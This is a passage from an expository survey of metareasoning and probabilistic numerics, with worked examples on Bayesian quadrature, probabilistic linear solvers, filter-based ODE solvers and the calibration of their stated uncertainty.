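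None of the comparisons includes a model that uses the same average number of tokens but spreads them evenly across questions, so it is hard to tell how much of the benefit comes from matching effort to difficulty and how much from writing more concisely. Other work from the same period adjusted length more directly. Daman Arora and Andrea Zanette (2025) shortened models' reasoning on mathematical problems by adding a length penalty to the reward for correct answers, and some systems let the user set a limit. According to *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)* (2025), De Sabbata and colleagues showed that training based on the value of computation can make a model adapt its effort, but they improved how models used their existing reasoning abilities without giving them new ways to monitor their own thinking.

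### The cost of deciding what to compute

The eleven-pass policy for testing N is worth about 0.005 to Alice, which five rounds of testing would use up. If working out the policy took more computation than those five rounds, she would have done better to discard N at once. She could first estimate whether the policy is worth working out, but the estimate takes computation too, and so does deciding whether to make it. The economist Barton Lipman analyzed this regress formally in 1991.

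*Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (2015) treats the regress as a reason to look for another theory of limited agents. When an agent subtracts a penalty from a policy's value for the computation used to evaluate it, the agent creates a new problem that also takes computation to solve. By the same reasoning, the agent should subtract a penalty for that computation too, and so on without end.

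The difficulty also arises in practice. *Metareasoning for Planning Under Uncertainty* (2015) considers agents that must reach a goal when their actions have partly random results, and must decide whether to plan further or act. For these problems, optimal metareasoning takes at most polynomially more time than the planning itself. This is still appreciably more work than planning, so the agent must also decide how to divide its time between the two. It also needs to know how its planning algorithm will behave, and having to learn this from experience makes the problem harder.

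An agent can escape the regress by following a fixed rule at some level without calculating whether the rule is worth following. If Alice has 10,000 numbers to test, the same eleven-pass policy brings her a net gain of about 49. Working out the policy is therefore worthwhile even if it takes as much computation as 40,000 rounds. Russell's tables and the threshold in the Go program were also worked out once, before play began.

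An agent can learn such a rule when nobody can work one out by hand. *Learning to select computations* uses the same kind of decision process as Hay and colleagues, and an agent can learn a policy for that process in advance. The trained language models, for example, do not estimate the value of their next token, because their weights already determine how much they tend to write.

Learning a policy in advance still takes computation. De Sabbata and colleagues' procedure generates about 57,000 chains of reasoning in training. At 200 tokens each, that is over 11 million tokens, not counting the computation needed to update the model. The larger model then uses about 107 fewer tokens per question than it did when prompted to reason, so it has to answer more than 100,000 questions to save as many tokens as were generated in training.

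A fixed rule can save far more computation than it took to find, which answers the practical objection. The theoretical objection remains, because nobody has shown that these rules are the best possible once the computation they require is counted. A rule that works well on one set of problems may also do badly on another, which is one possible explanation for the larger model's result on unfamiliar questions.

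### Problems with no fast exact solution

Even an agent that could ignore the computation spent on metareasoning might not find the optimal policy in a reasonable time. Conitzer and Sandholm prove this for three kinds of problem, under the usual assumption that NP-hard problems can't be solved quickly.

The newspaper's problem is one of them. Deciding whether the company can reach a given total saving is NP-complete, even if it knows exactly how much each hour will save in each city. The proof uses the knapsack problem, in which someone must choose the most valuable set of items that a bag can hold. Each item corresponds to a city where the algorithm achieves nothing for some time and then improves the route quickly. The initial delay is the item's weight, and the eventual saving is its value.

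Conitzer and Sandholm note that this kind of hardness may still allow methods that are fast when the numbers involved are small. If the newspaper divides its five hours into whole minutes, there are only 45,451 ways to share them among three cities. It can add more cities to the calculation one at a time, with at most 45,451 combinations to check for each, so a computer could easily handle a hundred cities.

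The second hard problem is choosing which actions to investigate. Suppose a robot can dig at one of three sites or not dig at all, which is worth 1. The first site may hold gold worth 5, the second silver worth 3 and the third copper worth 2. The chance of gold is one in eight, and the chances of silver and copper are each one in two. The tests for gold and copper take two units of time each, the test for silver takes three, and the robot has five. It should test for silver first. If it finds silver, it should test for gold, because copper is worth less than silver. If it doesn't, it should test for copper, which is much more likely than gold. With many sites, finding the best first test is NP-hard, even if each site allows only one test with two possible results.

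In the third problem, the agent investigates a single question but has several tests to choose from. A robot stands at the edge of a gap, which is equally likely to be a staircase, a hole or a canyon. Identifying a staircase is worth 2 and identifying a hole is worth 1, but a wrong guess would destroy the robot, so it walks away if it is unsure. If it has time for one test, it should check whether it is indoors, because this is the only test that can identify the gap by itself. If it has time for two, it should first drop a small object and listen for the impact. This test cannot identify the gap alone, but it shows which test to run next and raises the expected payoff from 1/3 to 5/12.

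This problem is NP-hard even if the state of the world determines the answer to each test. If the answers are partly random, it is PSPACE-hard, meaning at least as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and unlimited time. Researchers generally expect such problems to be harder than NP-complete ones. The robot's best next test depends on the answers so far, and the number of possible sequences of answers grows exponentially with the number of tests.

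Conitzer and Sandholm do not regard their results as an argument against metareasoning. Their proofs concern exact solutions in the worst case, so they do not rule out methods that are usually fast, methods for special cases, or approximations. The proofs also assume a fixed limit on computation, and Conitzer and Sandholm leave open what happens when computation instead reduces the agent's utility.

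Hay and colleagues' limit on the number of simulations covers part of that second case, but only when a single action is uncertain. For many actions they use an approximation called the blinkered policy. On the 25-action problem they compared its score with the best action rather than with an optimal policy, so the test does not show how far the blinkered policy falls short of an optimal one.

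## Numerical methods that return a probability distribution

Metareasoning takes the probabilities of a computation's possible results as given. Probabilistic numerics provides them for problems whose answer is a number, a list of numbers or a function. Typical examples are an integral, the solution of a system of linear equations, and the path of a body that obeys a differential equation. A computer can rarely find these answers exactly, because that would take infinitely many evaluations of a function or far too many steps. The answer is still fixed, and probabilistic numerics treats each evaluation as data about it, as a statistician treats measurements as data about the speed of light.

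Hennig, Osborne and Girolami (2015) made the case for the programme in *Probabilistic Numerics and Uncertainty in Computations*. Numerical analysts already study errors, but their theorems usually give only a rate, such as an error of at most c/n with c unknown. Programs also estimate their own errors as they run, mainly to decide when to stop, but Hennig and colleagues consider these estimates too informal to pass on to another program. If an integral feeds into an optimisation, and the optimisation into a simulation, the user needs to know how the errors combine. If each stage returns a probability distribution, the user can combine the errors with the ordinary rules of probability.

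### From Poincaré to O'Hagan

The idea dates back to at least 1896, when Henri Poincaré gave a probability of 1/10 that the sixth decimal of a number in a table of logarithms is a 6, although anyone willing to make the effort could find out (quoted in Ek, 2024, *Probabilistic Numerics*). Good made the same point about a digit of π half a century later. Poincaré added that the same reasoning applies to interpolation and numerical integration. He worked out a case in which an unknown function is a power series with independent, normally distributed coefficients, and asked for its probable value at one point given its values at n others.

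Oates and Sullivan (2019) recount in *A Modern Retrospective on Probabilistic Numerics* that early users of computers worried mostly about rounding. In 1947, John von Neumann and Herman Goldstine wrote that rounding errors are fully determined by the inputs but so complicated that it is best to treat them as random. Critics such as William Kahan later objected that numerical errors, unlike independent random errors, often have a great deal of structure.

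In 1959 Albert Sul'din used probability to design a numerical method rather than to describe its errors. He asked which rule for estimating an integral has the smallest average squared error if the function is a random path of Brownian motion. The answer was the trapezoidal rule, which joins the known values by straight lines and measures the area underneath. Mike Larkin went further in 1972 by returning a probability distribution for the integral. Oates and Sullivan regard this as the defining property of a probabilistic numerical method.

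Few people followed up Larkin's work. Persi Diaconis repeated Sul'din's observation in 1988 and asked whether other classical methods are also best estimates under some prior. Toni Karvonen and colleagues showed in 2018 that linear integration rules are, but the general question was still open a year later. In *Bayes-Hermite quadrature* (1991), O'Hagan explained that it makes sense to give a known function a probability distribution because, even with a formula, nobody knows the function's value at a given point until somebody calculates it.

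### Ten evaluations of x²

Suppose Alice wants the integral of f(x) = x² from 0 to 1, but can only evaluate f at 1/n, 2/n and so on up to 1. The true answer is 1/3, so the method is easy to check.

She needs a prior over functions, and the simplest choice is the Wiener process, the mathematical model of Brownian motion. Each path starts at 0, its changes over non-overlapping intervals are independent, and its change over an interval of length h is normal with mean 0 and variance h. The Wiener process is a Gaussian process, a distribution over functions under which the values at any finite set of points are jointly normal.

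The evaluations divide the interval into n gaps of width h = 1/n. Once Alice knows the values at both ends of a gap, values outside the gap give her no further information about the path inside, so she can treat each gap separately.

Inside a gap that starts at a, the expected path is the straight line between the two known values. Its integral is the area of a trapezoid,

h × [f(a) + f(a + h)] / 2,

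and the sum of these areas is the trapezoidal rule.

The actual path wanders around the line. At distances s ≤ t from the left end of the gap, the covariance between its two values is s(h − t)/h, which is zero at either end, where she knows the value. Adding up the covariances over all pairs of points gives the variance of the integral over the gap:

2 ∫₀ʰ ∫₀ᵗ s(h − t)/h ds dt = (1/h) ∫₀ʰ t²(h − t) dt = h³/12.

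The gaps are independent and there are n of them, so the variance of the whole integral is n × (1/n)³/12, or 1/(12n²).

With n = 10, Alice's estimate is 0.1 × (0.01 + 0.04 + … + 0.81 + 0.5) = 0.335. The standard deviation is √(1/1200), or 0.029. The actual error is 0.0017, about a seventeenth of the standard deviation.

The prior covers every continuous path from 0, including infinitely many that agree with x² at all ten points but differ in between. These paths play the same role as impossible worlds in epistemic logic. The formula for f rules them out, but Alice has used it only to compute ten values.

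Ignoring the formula is more reasonable when the formula is less helpful. Hennig and colleagues use exp(−sin²(3x) − x²), which a computer can evaluate in nanoseconds but whose integral from −3 to 3 has no simple expression. Even then, the method wastes information in the formula. Ek points out that this function is always positive and never exceeds exp(−x²), so its integral lies between 0 and √π (about 1.77). A normal distribution always puts some probability outside such limits.

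### What a smoother prior changes

Paths of the Wiener process have no well-defined slope anywhere. If Alice knows that f is smooth, she can choose a prior that reflects this, for example by modelling the *slope* of f as a Wiener process, so that f is the integral of a Wiener path. The expected path between evaluations is then a cubic curve that joins smoothly to its neighbours, instead of a straight line.

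Suppose she also takes the slope at 0 to be 0, which is correct for x². The same ten evaluations then give:

| Prior | Estimate | Standard deviation | Actual error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wiener process for f | 0.335 | 0.029 | 0.0017 |
| Wiener process for the slope of f | 0.33338 | 0.0004 | 0.00005 |

The gain grows with the number of evaluations, n. With 100 evaluations, the standard deviation falls by a factor of 10 under the first prior and about 100 under the second. Each further level of smoothness adds another power of n to the rate.

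This extra accuracy comes from the assumption, and a function that is rougher than the prior allows can lead to a bad estimate and a standard deviation that is far too small. There is also a choice to make even when the estimate is settled. If Alice multiplies the Wiener prior's variance by 100, the estimate is still 0.335, but the standard deviation becomes 0.29. Hennig and colleagues describe this as a general pattern in which one classical method corresponds to a whole family of priors that share an estimate and disagree about its uncertainty. (How far users can trust the stated uncertainty is therefore a separate matter from how good the estimate is.)

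O'Hagan tested whether a well-chosen prior improves accuracy in practice. He generated 500 random mixtures of two normal curves, typical of the functions that statisticians have to integrate, and compared his rules with Gauss–Hermite quadrature, a standard method for such functions. With five evaluations, Gauss–Hermite quadrature had a typical error of 0.034. His six rules, which differed in their assumptions about smoothness and overall shape, had errors between 0.009 and 0.024. He warned, however, that a comparison on one kind of function can mislead users who need to integrate another kind.

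For any Gaussian process with mean zero, the calculation has the same form. Let a be the list of observed values, K the table of prior covariances between them, z the list of their covariances with the integral, and z₀ the prior variance of the integral. The posterior has

mean zᵀK⁻¹a and variance z₀ − zᵀK⁻¹z.

The covariances z and z₀ are also integrals, and O'Hagan saw a danger of infinite regress if Alice had to estimate them numerically too. Inverting K also takes time proportional to n³, which may be more than the evaluations take. O'Hagan's answer was that, for a fixed prior and fixed points, somebody can work out the weights zᵀK⁻¹ once and publish them, much like Russell's stored tables for Othello. The *First International Conference on Probabilistic Numerics* (2025) included a dictionary, by François-Xavier Briol and colleagues, of cases in which the required integrals have an exact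 formula.

### The general definition

Cockayne, Oates and colleagues (2017), in *Bayesian Probabilistic Numerical Methods*, give a definition that covers integrals and other problems alike. It has these ingredients:

- an unknown object x, with a prior distribution μ over what it might be
- an information operator A, which gives the data a = A(x) that the computer obtains
- a quantity of interest Q(x), which is what the user wants to know
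- a rule B that turns μ and a into a distribution over the quantity of interest.

A method is Bayesian if B(μ, a) is the distribution of Q(x) after conditioning μ on A(x) = a. In Alice's example, x is the function f, A(x) is the list of ten values, and Q(x) is the integral. The definition constrains only the output, so a method can be Bayesian without representing a distribution over functions. Once the user has fixed the prior and the information, only one output is Bayesian.

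Classical methods also fit the scheme, as rules that do not use the prior and assign probability 1 to a single answer. They are Bayesian only when the data fully determine the answer.

Evaluations contain no measurement error, which creates a technical difficulty. The set of functions that pass exactly through ten given points has prior probability zero, and the usual form of Bayes' theorem would require dividing by that zero. Cockayne and colleagues use the disintegration theorem to show that the conditional distribution still exists under mild conditions and is essentially unique. This extends the definition beyond Gaussian priors, so a user could in principle include the knowledge that a function is positive. The simple formulas above then no longer apply, and the computer has to approximate the posterior by sampling.

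Cockayne and colleagues agree with readers who object that x is not random, and reply that the distribution represents somebody's uncertainty about a fixed x, as in any other Bayesian analysis of an unknown constant.

### A linear system, one combination at a time

Many scientific programs spend most of their time solving systems of linear equations, sometimes with millions of unknowns. A solver can stop long before it finds the exact solution, and then the user wants to know what remains uncertain.

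A small system shows how this works:

2x + y = 4
x + 3y = 7

The solution is x = 1, y = 2. Alice starts with a prior under which x and y are independent, each with mean 0 and variance 1. She then learns about the solution by adding multiples of the equations together.

Her current guess (0, 0) misses the right-hand sides by 4 and 7, so she starts by multiplying the first equation by 4 and the second by 7. The sum is 15x + 25y = 65, or 3x + 5y = 13.

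Next she conditions on this equation, so the solution must lie on the line 3x + 5y = 13. Under her prior, the most probable point on that line is (1.15, 1.91), the one nearest to her guess. She has no uncertainty left about 3x + 5y, but she has learned nothing about where the solution lies along the line. The standard deviation in that direction is still 1, which gives standard deviations of 0.86 for x and 0.51 for y.

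She then repeats the procedure from the new guess, whose errors on the two right-hand sides are in the ratio −7 to 4. Multiplying the equations by −7 and 4 and adding them gives y = 2x, which crosses the earlier line at (1, 2). Two independent combinations determine the two unknowns, so the variance is now 0.

In general, let the system be Ax = b and let s be the list of multiples. Alice learns the value of v·x, where v = Aᵀs, because it equals s·b. If her current mean is m and her covariance matrix is Σ, then

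new mean = m + Σv (s·b − v·m) / (v·Σv)
new covariance = Σ − (Σv)(Σv)ᵀ / (v·Σv).

If she has to stop early, the accuracy of her estimate depends heavily on which combinations she uses. If she had conditioned on the first equation alone, her estimate would have been (1.6, 0.8), several times further from the solution than (1.15, 1.91).

This is the idea behind BayesCG, a probabilistic relative of the conjugate gradient method, a standard classical solver. For a symmetric, positive definite A, the two methods give identical estimates at every step if they use the same combinations and the prior covariance is A⁻¹. Knowing A⁻¹ would make a solver unnecessary, so practical versions need another prior or an approximation. BayesCG is still under development. At the 2025 conference, Niall Vyas, Disha Hegde and Jon Cockayne presented a randomised procedure intended to make its stated uncertainty more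 accurate.

Other solvers put the prior on the inverse matrix, A⁻¹. Multiplying A by a vector t gives data about A⁻¹, because A⁻¹ turns the product At back into t. *Probabilistic numerics*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, reports that the running estimate of an inverse matrix in BFGS, a popular optimisation method, is the mean of a Gaussian distribution over the matrix's elements.

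### Following a differential equation

A differential equation gives the rate at which something changes. Suppose a substance decays at a rate equal to the amount left, so that y′ = −y, and the amount starts at 1. The exact solution is e^(−t). Most differential equations in science have no such formula, so a computer has to calculate the solution in small steps.

*Stable and Scalable Probabilistic Numerical Solvers for Stiff and High-Dimensional ODEs* (2026) defines the aim as a posterior distribution over y, given its starting value and that it satisfies the equation at a finite set of times. A filter can approximate this distribution. Engineers also use filters to track aircraft, alternately predicting a position and correcting it.

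Let the steps be 0.1 long, and let the prior for the slope y′ be a Wiener process that starts at −1, the slope at time 0. The first step goes as follows:

1. *Predict.* The expected slope stays at −1, so the expected amount at time 0.1 is 0.9.
2. *Evaluate.* According to the equation, an amount of 0.9 has a slope of −0.9.
3. *Correct.* The filter takes −0.9 as the slope at time 0.1. The expected slope now changes in a straight line from −1 to −0.9, with an average of −0.95, so the new estimate is 1 − 0.095 = 0.905.

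The true amount is 0.9048. Since y is the integral of its slope, the variance is h³/12, as for one gap in Alice's integral, and the standard deviation is 0.009. The filter then starts again from an amount of 0.905 and a slope of −0.9. After ten steps, its estimate for time 1 is 0.3694, with a standard deviation of 0.029, and the true value is 0.3679.

The first step gives the same estimate as Heun's method, a member of the classical Runge–Kutta family. Oates and Sullivan describe the link between this family and Gaussian filters as a key result of the field, because what is known about the classical solver can then be applied to the probabilistic one.

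The second step is approximate because the filter evaluated the slope at the predicted amount, 0.9, rather than the true amount, 0.9048, so −0.9 was not quite the slope of the real solution. Cockayne and colleagues therefore class filters as only approximately Bayesian. The first explicitly Bayesian solver for these problems, which John Skilling published in 1992, is also only approximately Bayesian.

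A more refined filter uses the fact that the slope depends on the amount. In this example, it would condition on "slope plus amount equals zero" instead of on a slope of −0.9. Such filters work better on stiff equations, in which some quantities change much faster than others and a simple method becomes unstable unless its steps are tiny. With thousands of quantities, however, the filter has to work with very large matrices. The 2026 paper develops solvers meant to be stable and fast enough for such systems.

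### Where to evaluate next

A distribution over the answer allows Alice to treat the next evaluation as a decision of the kind that metareasoning studies. Suppose her loss is the square of her error. The best single number to report is then the posterior mean, and her expected loss is the posterior variance. (If she reported a random draw from the posterior, her expected loss would be twice as large.)

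If she uses equally spaced points that end at 1, and each evaluation costs 1/6000, her total expected loss is

1/(12n²) + n/6000,

which is smallest at n = 10. Reducing the cost of an evaluation by a factor of 1,000 would justify only ten times as many points.

She can also choose better positions. For the Wiener prior, Cockayne and colleagues give the best positions as 2i/(2n + 1), for i from 1 to n, with a variance of 1/(3(2n + 1)²). With ten points, the last is at 20/21 rather than 1, and the standard deviation falls slightly, from 0.029 to 0.0275. A value at the end of the interval is less useful because the function is unknown on only one side of it.

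Planning ahead matters here too. If Alice can make only one evaluation, the best place is 2/3, which leaves a variance of 1/27. If she is then allowed a second, the best place is 1/3, which reduces the variance to 1/54. If she had planned both together, she would have chosen 2/5 and 4/5, for a variance of 1/75. Choosing one point at a time therefore makes the final variance nearly 40% larger.

But she never needs the results to decide where to evaluate next. For a fixed Gaussian prior, the posterior variance z₀ − zᵀK⁻¹z does not depend on the observed values a, so she can plan every evaluation in advance. In the primality test, by contrast, a single failure meant she should stop.

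The results matter when Alice is also learning about the prior. If the first few values of f vary more than she expected, she may raise the overall variance, which makes further evaluations more valuable. They also matter when she is looking for something other than an integral. In Bayesian optimisation, which Jonas Mockus developed from the 1970s, the aim is to find where a function is lowest. After each evaluation the program updates a distribution over the function, then picks a point where the function's value seems likely to be low or is still poorly known. Ek asks whether this counts as probabilistic numerics, since the distribution is over the function and the program usually reports only a single best point.

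Solvers for differential equations can also adapt their step length, taking short steps where the solution changes quickly. Until recently, adaptive probabilistic solvers needed too much memory for demanding problems. At the 2025 conference, Nicholas Krämer presented a version that needs far less.

In all these calculations, the best points are those that give the most accurate final estimate. *Optimality Criteria for Probabilistic Numerical Methods* (2019) objects that this criterion overlooks the main purpose of the method, which is to describe the uncertainty. The best points may be different for someone who wants a reliable distribution.

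### Larger problems and uncertain inputs

Sophia Seulkee Kang and colleagues have since adapted Bayesian quadrature to sums over discrete sets, where there are no intermediate points to estimate (*Proceedings of the 2nd International Conference on Probabilistic Numerics*, 2026). They prove that, under a broad range of conditions, their estimate improves much faster than one from random sampling as the number of evaluations grows.

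Tim Weiland, Marvin Pförtner and Philipp Hennig developed a solver for equations that involve both space and time. It requires the equation to hold on average over small cells, rather than at chosen points as earlier solvers did. They found that this made much larger simulations practical, including one of a tsunami.

Juntao Chen, Chris Oates and Markus Rau run an unmodified program at increasing levels of precision, treat the outputs as data, and predict what the program would produce at infinite precision. Their approach can be applied to almost any existing code, although there are usually few runs to learn from.

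In many applications the inputs are uncertain as well. Suppose Alice knows only that the initial amount of the decaying substance has mean 1 and standard deviation 0.05. This is empirical uncertainty, and it contributes a standard deviation of about 0.018 to her prediction at time 1. With ten steps, the solver contributes 0.029, for a combined standard deviation of 0.034. With 100 steps, the solver's contribution falls to 0.003 and the combined figure to 0.019. More steps cannot bring it below about 0.018, because Alice would have to weigh the substance to learn more about the initial amount.

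Standard probabilistic solvers do not clearly separate the two kinds of uncertainty. Mathias Van Gompel and colleagues, also in the 2026 proceedings, warn that such a solver may wrongly reduce the uncertainty about the starting amount just because it has taken more steps. *Propagating Model Uncertainty through Filtering-based Probabilistic Numerical ODE Solvers* (Yao, Tronarp and Bosch, 2025) avoids this by solving the equation separately for several possible inputs and averaging the results. This averaging is itself a numerical integral with its own error, so Van Gompel and colleagues use Bayesian quadrature for it and add that error to the total.

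## Whether the stated numerical errors can be trusted

When Alice estimated the integral of x² from ten evaluations, the standard deviation was 0.029 and the actual error was 0.0017. The error will be the same every time she repeats the calculation. Critics object that such an error is not random, so a probability distribution over it means nothing. *Frank-Wolfe Bayesian Quadrature* (2015) says it was unclear whether these distributions were a sensible measure of numerical error by frequentist standards, which judge a method by how often it is right over many repetitions. It adds that this doubt had probably discouraged people from using them.

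Bayesians reply that the distribution describes Alice's uncertainty about a fixed answer. This justifies having a distribution but not any particular one, since a standard deviation of 0.29 would also have described a possible state of uncertainty.

The figure of 0.029 is also a worst-case error, which does not involve probability. Let T be the integral of the squared slope of f from 0 to 1. Among functions that start at 0 and have T no greater than 1, the largest error the trapezoidal rule can make with ten equal gaps is 0.029. Karvonen, Wynne and colleagues (2020), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation and Uncertainty Quantification for Gaussian Process Approximation*, explain that the standard deviation equals a worst-case error of this kind for Gaussian processes in general. For other values of T, the bound is 0.029 × √T. Since x² has T = 4/3, its error cannot exceed 0.033. This bound is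 correct but 20 times the actual error, and for most functions Alice would not know T.

### Drawing problems from the prior

A frequency test needs something that varies between repetitions. Cockayne, Graham and colleagues (2020), in *Testing whether a Learning Procedure is Calibrated*, vary the problem:

1. Draw an unknown object from the prior. For Alice, this is a random path of the Wiener process.
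2. Compute the data, here the path's values at her ten points, and give them to the method.
3. Find the percentile of the method's output distribution at which the true answer falls.

A numerical method is strongly calibrated if, across many randomly drawn problems, the percentiles at which the true answers fall in its output distributions are spread evenly from 0 to 100. Its 90% intervals then contain the true answer for 90% of the problems. If the method is overconfident, too many true answers fall near the ends of its distributions, and if it is overcautious, too many fall near the middle.

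An exact Bayesian method is always calibrated when the problems come from its own prior. So is a method that ignores the data and returns the prior, which means a calibrated method can be useless. Cockayne and colleagues also define weak calibration, which requires only that random draws from the method's outputs, taken over all the problems, have the same distribution as the prior. This is easier to test but can miss gross errors. Suppose a quantity has prior mean 0 and variance 1, and the measurement noise also has variance 1. After a reading of 2, the posterior mean should be 1. A method that reverses the sign of every reading would give −1 and still be weakly calibrated.

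The test is more informative when the problems come from somewhere other than the method's own prior. Cockayne and colleagues tested five probabilistic solvers for differential equations on a predator-prey model. They drew the model's growth and interaction rates at random 100 times and examined each solver's distribution for the two populations at the final time. No solver failed the weak calibration test, but four clearly failed the strong one for both populations. The fifth passed the strong test for one population only, perhaps because it searched exhaustively for good settings of its prior, which can take more computation. Of the filter-based solvers, one was overconfident and another was underconfident. These failures were fairly large, since with only 100 draws the test does not reliably detect smaller departures from an even spread.

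Cockayne and colleagues used one setting per solver and did not claim to rank the solvers, but their experiment does show that a distribution derived from Bayesian principles can still give the wrong error for a solver on an ordinary problem. *Bayesian Inference of Discretization Error Means in ODEs via Ensemble Kalman Filtering* (2026) places the prior on the error itself instead of on the solution. A user can then include what classical analysis has established about the error, and the method also estimates the error from observations of the system.

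Testing a slow solver hundreds of times may be impractical, and small tests are hard to interpret. For example, correct 95% intervals miss at least three of 20 true answers about 8% of the time. *Calibration Assessment for Nested Uncertainty Sets* (2026) presents a general method that gives a probability distribution for the coverage of intervals at every level. The method can use relatively few simulations to test whether a model is systematically overcautious or overconfident.

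All these tests average over many problems. For a single fixed problem, statisticians look for Bernstein–von Mises theorems, which guarantee that a posterior's intervals have the right coverage as the data accumulate. These guarantees can fail when the unknown is a function, as in Alice's integral. *Bernstein–von Mises theorems for Bayesian probabilistic numerics* (2026) develops such theorems for numerical methods.

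### Estimating the scale from the data

Alice simply assumed that her function varies as much as a standard Wiener path. Her ten values affect the estimate but not the standard deviation, so, as Briol, Oates and colleagues (2015) point out in *Probabilistic Integration*, the stated uncertainty is valid only if the prior is right. The usual remedy is to multiply the prior variance by a factor σ² and estimate σ² from the data. For the Wiener prior, the maximum likelihood estimate is

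σ² = (1/n) × Σ (change in f over each gap)² / h,

where h = 1/n is the width of a gap. Each term averages 1 for a standard Wiener path. For x² the formula gives σ² = (4n² − 1)/(3n³), which is 0.133 when n = 10. The standard deviation falls from 0.029 to 0.029 × √0.133, or 0.011. In general it is about n^(−3/2)/3.

Leave-one-out cross-validation is another way to estimate σ². Alice predicts each value from all the others, divides the squared error by the variance she expected, and averages the results. *Comparing Scale Parameter Estimators for Gaussian Process Interpolation* (2023) compares the two estimators under this same prior. For x² they give:

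| How Alice sets the scale | Standard deviation, n = 10 | Standard deviation, n = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 1 | 0.029 | 0.0029 |
| Maximum likelihood | 0.011 | 0.00033 |
| Cross-validation | 0.0056 | 0.000058 |
| *Actual error* | *0.0017* | *0.000017* |

Setting the scale by maximum likelihood is clearly better than fixing it, but it still overstates the error, and by a larger factor as points are added. The standard deviation is about six times the actual error with ten points and 20 times with 100. Rescaling the Wiener paths makes them flatter but no smoother. Over a short gap of length h, a path still typically changes by an amount proportional to √h, which is much larger than the change in x², which is proportional to h.

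Cross-validation gives a standard deviation about 3.4 times the error in both cases, which seems better. But nearly all of its estimate comes from the last point, which Alice has to predict from points on one side only. Without that point, the standard deviation for n = 100 would be 0.000004, about a quarter of the actual error.

Karvonen and colleagues prove that, with this prior and equally spaced points, the pattern for maximum likelihood holds for any function that starts at 0 and has a bounded second derivative. The error divided by the stated standard deviation shrinks at least as fast as 1/√n. Such overcaution may be common, because the functions people study are typically smoother than the paths of the priors they use, as *On the Inference of Applying Gaussian Process Modeling to a Deterministic Function* (2020) notes.

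Overconfidence is more dangerous, but estimating the scale gives some protection against it. The sum in the formula for σ² is close to T when n is large, so the stated standard deviation is roughly the worst-case error divided by √n. The actual error can therefore be at most about √n standard deviations, or ten when n = 100. Karvonen and colleagues prove similar limits for a wide class of priors. Up to a slowly growing logarithmic factor, the limit holds even for many functions rougher than the prior assumes. With a fixed scale, the ratio of the actual error to the stated standard deviation could grow much faster. For example, if the prior assumes two more derivatives than the function has, the only limit they derive for an integral over one variable grows like n².

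They also tested a version of Alice's smoother prior on six functions, with up to 256 evaluations. For the two roughest functions, the method appeared to become overconfident as evaluations accumulated, though apparently more slowly than the √n limit allows. For two of the smoother ones, the stated and actual errors shrank at about the same rate.

These results describe what happens as n grows, and Karvonen and colleagues warn that they do not guarantee anything for a particular n. Suppose Alice's function were sin²(10πx), which is 0 at all ten of her points. Her estimates of the integral and σ² would both be 0, and so would her standard deviation. She would be certain that the integral is 0, when it is actually 1/2. The results also cover only the scale, while most applications have other parameters to estimate, such as the distance over which the function's values remain correlated.

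### Why the Bayesian conjugate gradient method is poorly calibrated

Cockayne, Oates and colleagues (2018) developed BayesCG in *A Bayesian Conjugate-Gradient Method* to indicate how large the error may be when a solver stops early. But Vyas, Hegde and Cockayne (2025) write in *Randomised Postiterations for Calibrated BayesCG* that BayesCG "suffers from poor calibration".

Alice's two equations, 2x + y = 4 and x + 3y = 7, show how this can happen. After one step her estimate was (1.15, 1.91), with a standard deviation of 1 along the one direction still uncertain. The true solution, (1, 2), is only 0.17 away. This might be luck, so suppose she draws many pairs x and y from her prior, computes the right-hand sides, and takes one step for each. The stated variance is always 1, but the mean squared error is 5/9.

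The discrepancy comes from how she chose to combine the equations. She multiplied them by their right-hand sides, 4 and 7, which depend on the solution. The updating formula assumes she fixed the multiples in advance, so it leaves out the information they give about the solution. If she had always used the first equation alone, the mean squared error would have been exactly 1, as stated.

Researchers tried to improve BayesCG by constructing its prior from extra iterations, called postiterations. Vyas and colleagues report that this helped with the computation but did not fix the calibration. They propose a randomised version, prove that it improves calibration, and find in experiments that it also gives more accurate uncertainty estimates when a later calculation uses the solution. The randomised version keeps the fast convergence that makes the conjugate gradient method attractive.

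Richardson's method, a slower classical method, can be calibrated by design. Each step adds to the current guess a fixed multiple of the differences between the equations' right-hand sides and the values the guess gives. Cockayne, Graham and colleagues describe a probabilistic version that applies this step to every point of the prior distribution. The step transforms the error and the spread in the same way, so if they match at the start, they continue to match.

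With ε = 0.4, Alice's first step gives (1.6, 2.8), with a standard deviation of 0.45 for each unknown, which matches the typical error over many draws from the prior. After two steps the standard deviation is still 0.2, whereas BayesCG has reached the exact solution. Alice is therefore choosing between accurate error estimates and faster convergence.

### Gaussian processes that count unfinished computation

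Linear systems also arise when statisticians fit a Gaussian process to a large dataset. With N measurements, exact calculation takes time proportional to N³, so programs use approximations. Wenger, Pleiss and colleagues (2022) observe in *Posterior and Computational Uncertainty in Gaussian Processes* that the resulting distributions include the uncertainty from limited data but none from the approximation. Their methods add the two uncertainties together.

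Let K be the table of covariances between the measurements and k(x, X) the list of covariances between the function at a new point x and the measurements. The exact calculation needs K⁻¹. After i steps, the program has an approximation Cᵢ, and its stated variance at x is the sum of

mathematical uncertainty: k(x, x) − k(x, X) K⁻¹ k(X, x)
computational uncertainty: k(x, X) (K⁻¹ − Cᵢ) k(X, x).

More measurements reduce the mathematical uncertainty. More computation reduces the computational uncertainty, which reaches 0 when Cᵢ equals K⁻¹.

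The same split applies to Alice's integral. Suppose she has all ten values of x² but has had time to process only those at 0.2, 0.4 and so on up to 1. With the scale fixed at 1, her variance is 1/300. Processing all ten values would still leave a variance of 1/1200, and the other 3/1200 comes from the five values she has not used. The combined standard deviation is 0.058. If she reported 0.029, the standard deviation after processing all ten values, she would overstate her accuracy.

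Wenger and colleagues prove that the combined variance is a tight worst-case bound on the squared error, in the same sense as Alice's 0.029. Accounting for the computational uncertainty improved predictions on benchmark data. But the bound does not ensure calibration. Alice's estimate from five values is 0.340, so the actual error is 0.0067, about a ninth of the stated 0.058. A program that uses the measurements to choose which combinations of the data to process can also have the problem that affects BayesCG. *Calibrated Computation-Aware Gaussian Processes* (2024) is about calibrating these methods.

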